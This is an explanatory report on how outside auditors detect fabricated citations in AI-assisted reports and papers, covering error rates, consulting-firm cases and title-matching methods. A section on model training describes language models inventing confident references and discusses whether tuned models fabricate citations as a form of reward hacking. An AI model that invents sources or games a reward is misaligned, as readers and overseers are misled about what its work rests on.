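# Outside Audits of AI-Assisted Professional Work: Methods, Error Rates and Reliability

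## What an outside audit tries to establish

An outside audit is an examination of a finished professional document, such as a scientific paper, court filing or consultant's report, by someone who did not produce it and usually cannot see how it was made. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many professionals have drafted such documents with the help of language models, programs that generate text from statistical patterns in very large collections of writing. Some of these documents, including a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government, cite works that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that about 147,000 invented citations entered four collections of papers in 2025.

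Several kinds of auditor do this checking. Expert readers notice errors involving their own work. Nature (2026) reported that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a citation that presented his unpublished preprint as an article in that journal. Journalists follow up such finds. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) describes how The Observer did so after Ben Williamson came across citations to a "phantom article" under his own name. Academics such as Zhao and colleagues count problems across whole literatures. Conference chairs screen papers before publication. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) notes that final checks at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers. Courts examine filings and can punish the lawyers who sign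 them. Detection companies such as GPTZero sell software that flags suspect references or machine-written prose, and they publish what it finds at well-known venues.

### Five claims that need different evidence

When an auditor announces that something is wrong with a document, the announcement may contain any of five claims:

1. A cited work does not exist. This calls for an existence check, a search to establish whether the work exists as the citation describes it.
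2. A real work does not support the statement that cites it. Someone has to read the work and compare, which is a support check.
3. An AI wrote the text. The evidence may be statistical, from an AI-text detector (software that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a passage), or it may be a provenance record: drafts, version history or logs that show how the writing went.
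4. AI caused the error. The auditor has to connect a particular mistake to a particular tool's output, and in practice that takes a log or an admission.
5. A named person is to blame. That depends on who did what, whose job it was to check, and which rules applied.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. A consulting firm states in a report on rural schools that cash payments to families raise attendance by 12 percent. In a footnote, the firm cites L. Harrow and M. Osei, "Attendance Incentives in Rural Schools," *Journal of Rural Schooling*, volume 31, issue 2 (2019), pages 114–131. An auditor searches the main indexes of published research and does not find the paper.

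A failed lookup alone settles little, because indexes have gaps. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) audited 50 survey papers and never counted a failed lookup as evidence of non-existence. Of the references that needed a closer look, 19 turned out to be real works missing from the indexes. But this footnote is specific enough to test in other ways. The journal's contents page for that issue lists a different article on pages 114–131, and Harrow and Osei both reply that they have never published together. The auditor can now confidently call this a fabricated reference, meaning a citation to a work that does not exist, whoever or whatever invented it. (If the two had published the article a year earlier in another journal, the footnote would contain only a metadata error, meaning a wrong detail in a citation to a real work.) A support check is impossible here because there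 is no source to read, though the statement about attendance may still be true.

The footnote cannot show whether an AI wrote the report. A person may have written every sentence and asked a chatbot only for a source, or may not have used a chatbot at all.

It is hard to establish whether AI caused a false reference, because papers cited non-existent works before chatbots existed. The best-documented case is "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two co-authors, which Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a reference. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found it cited in nearly 400 articles. Most were conference papers, and the most likely explanation is that the writers filled in a template and forgot to delete the sample. Such errors also spread when writers copy references from other papers. Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost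 References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, examined a non-existent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar, which creates placeholder entries for works it can find only in other papers' bibliographies. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, but they came from such poor outlets that Tay did not fully trust the dates. For smaller faults in references, Jeremiah (2026), in *Broken citation or academic misconduct?*, lists causes such as reference managers that import bad data, errors in publishers' own records and broken identifiers.

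Researchers can learn more about AI's role by studying many references together than by judging each case. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that matched no known work before language models were widely used, took that as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to AI. The excess is good evidence that AI has added many fabricated references to the literature, but it does not identify which ones. Badalova and Mayr make a similar point about a large audit of biomedical papers in The Lancet, where paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate manipulation remain possible sources of the fabricated references.

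Blame is at least as uncertain. A junior analyst, a subcontractor or an editor may have added the consulting firm's footnote, and the partner who signed the report may have had a duty to check it, whoever added it.

### Why language models invent references

References are easy to imitate because their form hardly varies: surnames, year, title, journal, volume, pages. *GhostCite* (2026) describes how a model can fill that template with names, venues and terms that are common in a field, producing an entry that looks real. Recalling a real reference is hard because a paper's subject doesn't determine who wrote it or which volume it appeared in. A model can get these details right only if it learned them in training.

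*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of errors on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After the first stage of training, in which a model is fitted to a huge body of text, its error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that occur only once in the text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes.

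Obscure papers pose much the same problem for language models as rarely mentioned birthdays. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 produce 100 computer science references without a search engine and checked each by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 cited a real paper but had details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced the entry almost word for word.

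That explains why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a confident wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to grading. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers tune their models to score well on these tests.

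Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used 900 questions in law, science and medicine to compare base models, which have had only the first stage of training, with models that had gone through later tuning. The prompts varied in whether they asked for citations. Asking for them raised fabrication sharply in the tuned models but not, on the whole, in the base models. The difference between the two effects was 41.5 percentage points across fifteen model versions. A crude scoring program trained only on the surface features of citations, not on whether the works existed, scored the tuned models' answers higher 86% of the time, essentially because they cited more. This fits the view that training rewards the appearance of scholarship. But Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven," because a model that simply follows a request for sources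 would behave the same way. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted false citations from several models by their distance from real works and found that most were garbled versions of something real. It classed only 6% as outright fabrications. In one of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 answered a request for marketing papers with an article whose first two authors, opening words and journal each came from a different genuine source. İlter calls this a chimeric reference, in which each element is plausible and some are real, but the publication they describe does not exist. *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, by Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), tested nine models and found that all of them got authors' names wrong more often than titles or years. When a prompt asked for fifteen references,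 one of the better models got 40% of titles right and 13% of author fields. A fake citation may therefore have a title close enough to a real one to satisfy a hurried reader.

Connecting a model to a search engine helps, but how much depends on the design. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten systems, all now superseded, and found that 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited did not open and had no record in the main internet archive. By contrast, Tay ran 100 references from two specialised academic search tools through a checker and found no fabrications. Such tools retrieve real papers first, then use ordinary code to confirm that each citation matches one of them. A bibliography with no fabricated references is therefore not evidence that the work was done without AI.

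### Working backward from the finished text

The auditor of the rural schools report wants to know how a footnote came to be written. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) treats this as an inverse problem, in which a text's history must be inferred from the finished words. It contrasts this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. The interrogator can follow up a strange answer with another question, but a reader of a finished essay has only the fixed text, which very different histories could have produced. For example, a person may write a draft, have a model revise it, and then rewrite the revision. For Schnell's own article, a model supplied early structures and parts of early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most of the sections, which readers know only because the article includes a record of the process.

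It is also unclear what "written by AI" should mean. The instructions for an experiment in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) ask separately who originated a text's ideas and who wrote its prose, and allow the answer "both" for each. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a tool that records the writing process, points out that a detector cannot tell a human draft that AI polished or translated from substantial machine writing that a person later edited. An employer may allow only the first.

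Schnell describes a chain of inference from a detector's finding that a text statistically resembles machine text, to a conclusion about the kind of source, to a claim about what a particular person did, and finally to a claim that the person broke a rule. Each step needs evidence that the previous one does not supply. To show that someone broke a rule, an auditor therefore needs evidence beyond the text, such as drafts, logs or an interview with the author. Unlike a court, a journalist or an academic cannot order people to explain themselves and can only ask.

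### Error rates and the precision of a flag

Even the simplest claim, that a cited work does not exist, usually begins with software that flags suspicious items. The software makes mistakes, which four quantities help describe. The false positive rate is the share of sound items, such as real references or human-written texts, that a test wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of faulty items that it misses. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are faulty. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, which is what a person who receives a flag needs to know.

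Precision follows from the other three. Let b be the base rate, s the share of faulty items that the test catches (one minus the false negative rate) and f the false positive rate. Out of all the items examined, a fraction bs are faulty and flagged, while a fraction (1 − b)f are sound and flagged anyway. Hence:

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

A checker can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the references it flags. Suppose an auditor runs one over 10,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated. The checker catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980, or about 200. The auditor therefore receives about 219 flags, of which 19 are correct, a precision of about 9%.

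A checker that caught all 20 would barely improve precision, since the 200 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.2%, would raise precision to about 49%. The assumed base rate is not unfairly low, since İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The same arithmetic applies to AI-text detectors. Schnell imagines a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine essays. If 1% of essays are machine-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct. That share rises to 95% if half the essays are machine-written. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this to the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a positive result by the quality of the test and forgetting how rare the condition is.

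The checker is still useful because it has reduced 10,000 references to about 219, which a person can review in a few days. In this review, called adjudication, someone examines the evidence for each flagged item and decides whether the flag is correct. Flags become findings only after adjudication, so problems arise when somebody publishes results or punishes someone based on the raw flags.

The two error rates also differ in how easy they are to measure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could estimate its detectors' false positive rates from essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but not their false negative rates in its own data, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

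### What dependable accountability would require

Outside audits can hold professionals to account only if people who submit unchecked machine output have good reason to expect to be caught, and people who did the work properly have little reason to fear a false charge. An audit must pass five tests to meet both conditions.

Auditors need to know their false positive and false negative rates for the kind of document they are auditing. Error rates measured on student essays are a poor guide to error rates on legal briefs. Auditors also need to check enough reports, and enough of each report. If they examine only one report in a thousand, a careless firm can reasonably gamble on not being audited, and if they check only whether sources exist, a report can pass while misrepresenting every source it cites.

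The people accused need a chance to see the evidence and answer it before the finding becomes public. The consulting firm could then produce the version history and show where the footnote came from. The auditor should be independent and have nothing to gain from a high count of errors. A company that sells detection software does not obviously meet that condition.

Finally, a proven fault needs a consequence that matches what the auditor has proved. arXiv, the online repository of research papers, now bans authors for a year on "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check AI-generated content, and Tay reports that arXiv's examples of such evidence include invented references. Read strictly, the rule requires proof that AI was involved, and a non-existent reference does not prove that. A rule that held authors responsible for every entry in their bibliographies would require auditors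 to check only whether each reference exists. It would also cover authors who left the template's Van der Geer reference in their papers.

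## Finding suspect reports: the consulting and government cases

Outsiders audit few of the reports that consulting firms and governments publish. Those they do audit are usually chosen in one of three ways. An expert notices a source that can't be right, a journalist goes looking for faults, or a detection company runs its software over a large batch of documents. Each method finds some faults and misses others, so the faults found in a report depend partly on how it was chosen.

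### An expert reader: Deloitte Australia

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review its system for imposing automated penalties on welfare recipients. The final report came out on 4 July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited a book supposedly by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He knew at once that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret," he said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025).

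Most readers would have missed the errors in Deloitte's citations. Shmatko, Esau and Cui point out in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution* that Crawford did publish a book with Federation Press in 2017, *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. Deloitte wrongly credited her with two others from the same publisher, both with titles beginning "The Rule of Law". It also cited a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", a name that combines those of the judge Melissa Perry and the academic Natalie Cujes. Someone who knows these people would see the mistakes immediately, but an official who commissions a welfare review may well not.

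Rudge took his find to the Australian Financial Review, whose reporters confirmed that the report contained many other invented sources and quotations, including a quotation attributed to a federal court judgment. The department then did its own review and found more than 50 suspect citations. Deloitte replaced the bad references, apologised, and refunded A$98,000, about 22% of its fee. EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* notes that the revised version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. It never conceded that AI had produced the false references, so even in this well-known case, AI's role in the errors is a strong inference but not confirmed.

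Shmatko and colleagues, who work for the detection company GPTZero, later ran the original report through the company's citation checker. They judged 19 of the report's 141 citations to be fabricated according to their introduction, and 20 according to the body of their article. Their table has 20 rows but covers only 13 different works, because Deloitte cited some works more than once. Six of the rows are for a single non-existent book attributed to Crawford.

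The test for inclusion was also looser than the word "fabricated" suggests. The table lists citations that the software and a human expert agreed were either fake or unavailable online. One is a policy brief from the Australian Council of Social Service that Deloitte marked as a copy on file with the author, so it may exist offline. Shmatko and colleagues treated another document on file with the author as only uncertain.

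They found problems with 11 more citations, and the software had passed four of these as real before the expert objected. In one case it accepted a citation because it found the same one in a government document about Deloitte's errors. Publicity about a bad reference can therefore make it harder for software to catch, which is a reason to run such checks on a report before the press covers it.

Rudge's kind of audit takes almost no effort and rarely produces a false alarm, because the expert already knows the literature. But it depends on an expert happening to read a page where they can recognize an error. Rudge spotted one book, a false title attributed to a colleague of his, and a newspaper and a government department found the rest. The report might still be unchallenged if it hadn't named his colleague.

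### Journalists: the MAHA report and Newfoundland and Labrador

A reporter can check a single document from start to finish and call the people it names. In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, a US government body chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. A week later, reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that at least seven of its more than 500 references were to works that did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written a paper listed under her name. The Washington Post then found that some links contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to its citations. The marker is much stronger evidence of AI use than a reference to a nonexistent paper, because a person typing out a reference would have no reason to add it. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press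 secretary, blamed "formatting issues", and the government posted a corrected version.

Later that year The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, examined a 526-page plan for staffing the province's health service. The government had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for it. The plan cited research papers that did not exist, including one attributed to the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy, who confirmed that the paper was not real. The provincial government had said nothing publicly when Fortune (2025) covered the story in November, six months after the plan came out. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and promised to correct a small number of citations. It came closer than most firms to admitting the cause, saying that its staff had not used AI to write the plan but had used it selectively to support a few of the references.

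Reporters tend to choose documents that their readers already care about. Both of these were official public health papers, and one had a famous and divisive sponsor. A marketing report on customer loyalty cards is unlikely to get the same attention unless someone else finds the errors first.

### Scanning in bulk: PwC and Accenture

GPTZero has tried to find suspect reports without relying on luck. The first instalment of its *Chasing the Hallucinations* series, about an EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes, describes an automated pipeline that finds public reports from major consulting firms and scans them for false references with the checker that GPTZero sells. A staff member then checks what the software flagged before GPTZero publishes its findings.

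A scan like this needs no tip and covers documents that no specialist would read closely, but it cannot cover reports that firms deliver privately to clients. Because it starts from the references, it is also likely to miss a report that has none, or one whose references are all real but don't support its claims.

In July 2026 the series covered four reports that PwC Middle East had published between 2024 and 2026. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* acknowledges that only four citations across all four reports meet the company's own definition of fabricated. One clear case is an article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh that does not appear in the journal volume PwC cited. Another partly matches a real article but has the wrong authors and date. GPTZero also found a link with a tracking tag that named ChatGPT, which is good evidence that somebody used the chatbot to find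 that source.

The most serious accusation concerned PwC's report *Transforming Governance*, which said that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using "Citizen Pulse", a PwC method for collecting citizens' feedback. GPTZero checked the sources cited for those four countries and found no mention of Citizen Pulse in any of them. In its headline, GPTZero accused PwC of hallucinating a product and its government customers, but further down it acknowledged that PwC Australia had run surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023. If Citizen Pulse just means a survey, the Australian claim has some basis.

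The Financial Times checked GPTZero's findings before reporting them. Paul Esau, a GPTZero researcher, told the Financial Times that odd citation patterns had helped identify the suspect reports. One report cited three different sources within two pages for the same statistic about traffic accidents, though Esau accepted that the statistic itself was not fake. PwC did not explain how the errors got into its reports, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*.

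The summary that accompanies Constantin (2026), *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, describes the reports as "full of fake footnotes", but GPTZero had counted only four fake ones. The reports did contain many other bad footnotes, including some that led to government home pages.

In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 15 of 89 citations in a 2025 paper on agricultural policy that Accenture's African arm had produced with IE University. It also flagged 7 of 102 and 9 of 54 citations in two arXiv papers by Accenture researchers, which were not official company publications, bringing the total to 31 of 245. The Financial Times looked at examples from the agriculture paper and reported factual errors and claims that the cited sources did not support. One example was a claim that AI had detected a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy. GPTZero said the study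 behind the figure was about cocoa in Africa.

Accenture told the Financial Times that its review of the agriculture paper had found "human error" and "no evidence" that AI was responsible. The company promised to correct and republish the paper but would not explain how it had reached its conclusion, which outsiders can't test without drafts or logs. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources and would correct any errors they confirmed.

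The headline of Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) contradicts the article, which explains that GPTZero also flags real publications with incorrect titles, dates or authors and concludes that the 31 flagged citations should not count as proven inventions. They also came from three papers, only one of which Accenture had co-published. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) called the agriculture paper's 15 flagged citations "as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies".

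### How the KPMG finding changed in the retelling

KPMG International published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. Agentic AI can carry out tasks with some independence, such as booking a trip rather than just describing the options. The report included short case studies of companies using AI in various countries and offered 45 endnotes as evidence.

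These endnotes were harder to check than a scientific bibliography because consulting firms often give only a title, a publisher or website and a year, with no web address. In its June 2026 investigation, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero looked for the page that KPMG's writers had most likely used and compared it with the endnote. It then put each endnote into one of four categories and, for all but the vaguest, judged whether the page supported the case study. The following table combines the two sets of judgements.

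| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Number | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exist" | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "Unsure" | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| "Hallucination" | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| "Unable to determine" | 12 | – | – | – |

An endnote was classed as "exist" if it closely matched a real page, apart from a detail such as the year. In the "unsure" group, the title was usually wrong but the rest was roughly right. For example, KPMG cited "Hybrid and Cashless Shopping Innovations" from the German supermarket chain REWE, whose actual press release is headed "Four ways to shop: REWE takes hybrid and cashless shopping to a new level".

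GPTZero generally used "hallucination" for citations with both a wrong title and a wrong author or date. For example, KPMG listed the telecoms company KPN as the author of "Advancing AI with Azure OpenAI Service", when the likely source is a Microsoft customer story with a different title. GPTZero did not apply its labels consistently. It labelled one endnote with a wrong title and a wrong author "unsure", and another "hallucination" although the only fault it listed was the title.

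The "unsure" and "hallucination" groups together make up the 28 references that GPTZero described as having paraphrased titles or false details attached to a real source. GPTZero named a probable source for each, so it did not show that any of the 45 endnotes cited a work that does not exist. By the definitions in the previous section, the 28 are metadata errors, though unusually bad ones. The report contains no proven fabricated references, but some of the 12 that were too vague to match may be fabricated.

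GPTZero anticipated this objection and argued that a person working by hand might get one title wrong but would not paraphrase title after title, or list a company as the author of an article about that company. This is a reasonable argument that an AI tool compiled the endnotes, and GPTZero presents that claim as a suspicion. But the argument is evidence only about how the errors arose, not about whether the sources exist.

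The table also shows that only one of the five accurate references fully supported its case study, compared with six of the 16 "hallucinations". One of those five, cited for KPMG's claim about the Swiss bank UBS, was a magazine article that GPTZero found under almost exactly the title KPMG gave. An auditor who checked only whether sources existed would have passed the claim, but according to UBS it was false.

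That emerged when the Financial Times approached the organisations in the case studies. Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a reprint of the newspaper's article, records four replies:

- UBS said that KPMG's statements about AI agents in its investment advice, risk management and compliance work were "factually incorrect", and that it would ask KPMG to remove them.
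- Swiss Federal Railways confirmed that it was "not accurate" to say that it offered AI agents to plan and book journeys.
- Transport for London called a claim that it used AI agents to manage congestion "misleading".
- NHS Greater Manchester said that a claim about AI agents triaging patients "doesn't really align" with the press release it seemed to come from, which was about a tool for lung cancer.

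These replies are the strongest evidence in the case because they come from people who know what their organisations do, and because they don't depend on anyone's definition of a hallucination. About eight months after publication, KPMG took the report down from some of its websites while it investigated. A spokesman said the firm expected staff to follow its AI guidelines, including human checks of content and sources, but he did not say whether anyone had followed them for this report.

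Other outlets then repeated the story. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* reported five accurate references and 28 faulty ones, which is close to what GPTZero found. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported, as GPTZero had, that 40 of the 45 titles were fake, but left out GPTZero's explanation that most of the titles seemed to be loose paraphrases of real ones. Without that explanation, readers could take 40 fake titles to mean 40 fake sources.

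*KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the KPMG report as containing "mostly fabricated or misattributed citations and case studies" and presents AI as the established cause. This goes further than GPTZero, which had found fault with around half of the claims and only suspected an AI tool. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated.

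The organisations' replies also changed as other outlets reported them. In the headline of The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, UBS, the NHS and others say that KPMG's claims about them were "made up". The four replies that the Financial Times quoted were less blunt, and the NHS's was rather mild. Business Today (2026) reported that all four organisations had asked KPMG to remove the claims, whereas the Financial Times had reported this only of UBS.

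Published accounts could have diverged this far from GPTZero's findings without anyone inventing anything. GPTZero reported several numbers (5, 12, 16, 28 and 40) and used a category whose name suggests invention even where a real source exists. Each writer then had to compress this into a sentence or a headline. Anyone who wants to use such a finding should check the auditor's own table to see what each category contains.

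### How common the problem is

By the end of July 2026, GPTZero had published investigations of all the Big Four accounting and consulting firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. It described the results as an "industry-wide pattern". Readers can't judge that claim without knowing how many reports GPTZero examined.

According to Stokel-Walker, in *AI hallucinations appear to be creeping into consulting reports*, GPTZero had collected more than 3,000 consulting PDFs and run them through its software by the time its chief executive, Edward Tian, gave an interview about EY's report. By then it had found six reports full of fake citations, broken links and contradictory statistics. EY's was among the six, and Tian called it one of the most egregious.

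Six in 3,000 is 0.2%, but that figure can't tell us how many consulting reports contain fabricated references. GPTZero counted reports it considered *full* of problems, which might exclude a report with a single invented source. "So far" also suggests that the review was unfinished. GPTZero has not published how many of the 3,000 had any references to check, how many the software flagged, or how many of those a person then examined. If staff had examined only 50 flagged reports by then, six would be 12% of them.

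GPTZero also chose what to publish and when. It explained in its EY investigation that it would release one report at a time, so that individual examples would not be overlooked and it could illustrate the harm each one did. This is a sensible way to get attention, but it favours the worst and most recognisable cases. Journalists then choose which of these to cover. The accounting news site Going Concern wrote in *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* that it receives a hundred or more press releases a week, most of them "garbage", and that GPTZero's stood out for its subject line, which put the EY report at 72% AI-generated. The site would probably have ignored a finding of two doubtful footnotes in a report by an obscure firm.

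It may seem telling that all of the Big Four have been caught, but large firms publish so much that this could happen even if bad reports were rare. Suppose that one report in 500 is seriously faulty and that each firm has 1,000 reports online. If faults strike independently, the chance that a given firm has at least one bad report is:

1 − (499/500)^1000 ≈ 0.86

The chance of finding at least one faulty report at each of the four firms is about 0.86⁴, or 55%. If one report in 20 were faulty, it would be almost certain. Finding one bad report at each firm therefore does little to distinguish a rare problem from a common one. It also doesn't show which firm is the most careless, because GPTZero hasn't said how many reports it scanned from each.

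The cases show that large firms with formal rules on AI have published reports with references that nobody can have checked properly, and that clients have paid for some of these reports. KPMG's stayed online for months. The cases probably exaggerate how bad a typical faulty report is, since the auditors picked out striking ones. They may also understate how many faulty reports there are, since private reports aren't counted and false claims with real references are easy to miss.

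GPTZero has come closer to measuring a rate with academic papers. It checked more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and reported fabricated references in at least 53, or roughly 1%, according to Fortune (2026). The figure depends on how GPTZero defines a fabricated reference and on what its software missed, but it covers the whole of a clearly defined group of papers.

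To estimate how often consulting reports contain fabricated references, a researcher could list every report with references that the ten largest firms published in a year, draw 300 at random and have a person check every reference. If six of the 300 contain a fabricated reference, the best estimate for the whole group is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. If none do, the true rate is probably below about 1%. GPTZero could reduce the uncertainty sooner by publishing how many of the 3,000 reports it has already scanned had references, how many it flagged and how many its staff checked by hand.

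## Checking whether a cited source exists

İlter's re-audit of 50 survey papers on language models is a good guide to existence checks because it states each rule and archives the evidence for each verdict. İlter published it in November 2026 to replace an earlier version whose main result did not hold, and several of the rules are meant to prevent the same mistakes.

### Getting the references out of the document

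Authors who post papers on arXiv usually upload the source files, which contain the text and formatting commands that produce the PDF. Each reference is a separate entry in those files, so software can read it reliably. İlter extracted 9,281 references from these files.

Outsiders usually get a consulting report only as a PDF, which records the position of characters on the page but not where one reference ends and the next begins, so software has to infer the boundaries. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report in *HalluCitation Matters* that GROBID, a common program for this job, sometimes extracted only about 10 references from a paper with 50 because it lost the rest of the list after a page break. Extraction can also make a correct reference look false. If the software drops the space after an identifier, the identifier runs into the next word and the combined string doesn't lead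 to any source.

Some checkers use a language model to read the bibliography. Russinovich warns in the documentation for *RefChecker*, an open-source checker, that OpenAI's older model GPT-4o may invent identifiers while doing this. Anyone working from a PDF should compare each suspicious entry with the printed page before blaming the author.

The software then extracts the title, the authors and any identifier. The most useful identifiers are arXiv numbers and DOIs (digital object identifiers). A DOI has a prefix that belongs to a publisher or other registrant, followed by a suffix for the work. İlter's program removes punctuation and stray web addresses from the end of a DOI and rejects fragments too short to be complete.

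### Looking up identifiers and titles

İlter's program compares the title in the reference with titles in outside records and scores their similarity from 0 to 100%. It takes these steps in order and stops when one of them confirms the reference:

1. If there is a DOI, look it up in the system that covers all DOIs and compare the registered title with the cited one. A score of at least 85% verifies the reference. If the score is below 50%, the DOI probably belongs to another work, and the program notes this and moves on. It also notes a DOI that does not exist.
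2. If there is an arXiv number, compare the cited title with the paper's current title and with its first one, since authors sometimes rename their papers. Again, 85% is enough.
3. Search Crossref, a registry of works with DOIs, and OpenAlex, an index that combines Crossref's records with others. If the best match scores at least 85%, the program calls the reference verified, or a metadata error if it noted a bad identifier earlier.

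The program verified 93% of the references and then sorted the rest. It recorded an identifier mismatch if a DOI led to a different work and no search found the cited title. It set aside web pages, software and datasets as "grey literature", which scholarly indexes cover poorly. It classed a reference as a partial match if its best score was between 50% and 85%.

The remaining 45 references scored below 50% everywhere. The program labelled 37 of them "not found" because every lookup had finished, and the other 8 "not checked" because at least one lookup had not.

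A lookup can fail for reasons unrelated to the reference. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, refused automated requests during İlter's study, and a program that treated every failed lookup as "not found" would have counted each refusal as a missing paper. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a test of language models on orthodontic questions, also guarded against this error when it checked 143 DOIs. It recorded a DOI as absent only if both Crossref and the DOI resolver returned a definite "not found", and it first tried the method on five DOIs known to be real. Even a completed search that finds nothing shows only that the indexes searched have no such record.

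### Measuring how similar two titles are

The scores come from edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer title)

In *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, Shmatko and Esau give two pairs of titles that show the limits of this measure. "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" and "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone" are the British and American titles of one book. Turning one into the other takes 8 edits, and the longer title has 40 characters, including spaces and the apostrophe, so their similarity is 1 − 8/40, or 80%. "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo" and "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo" refer to different works, but 5 edits in 31 characters give a higher similarity of about 84%.

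No threshold can accept the first pair and reject the second. İlter's program would classify both as partial matches and leave them for a person to check. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai and colleagues used a stricter cut-off of 90%, which sends more real references to a person but lets fewer altered titles through.

A false title that differs from a real one by a single word can pass either threshold. Suppose the consulting firm's invented article, "Attendance Incentives in Rural Schools", resembles a real one called "Attendance Incentives in Urban Schools". Changing one title into the other takes three edits in 38 characters, so their similarity is 92%. İlter's program would still reject the match, because it requires every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the other title, and "rural" has none. The program also allows for missing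 subtitles by comparing titles with the parts before and after a colon.

### Chimeric references

Nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter found were chimeric. One of the audited papers, for example, cites an article whose title begins "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment" and attributes it to Zhang, Chen and Zhao in the proceedings of EMNLP 2024, a computational linguistics conference. REPE is a real method, but Zhu, Cheng and four colleagues introduced it at a different conference, ACL 2024, in a paper whose title begins "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners". The false reference has a DOI with the right prefix for EMNLP. A reader who knows of REPE and sees a familiar conference and a normal-looking DOI has little reason to look further.

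A correct identifier can be even more misleading. Madaan and colleagues presented Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own output, at NeurIPS 2023. Another chimeric reference gives Self-Refine an invented list of authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title, but includes the real paper's arXiv number. Because that number leads to a genuine paper about Self-Refine, a program that checks only whether identifiers work would accept the reference, even though the paper it describes does not exist.

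Comparing titles barely catches a change like this. The published title, "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback", has 52 characters. Adding a space and "with GPT-4" brings it to 63, so the two versions are about 83% similar, slightly below İlter's threshold. If the original title were 11 characters longer, the same addition would pass. The rule about substantive words wouldn't help, because "GPT-4" is too short to count.

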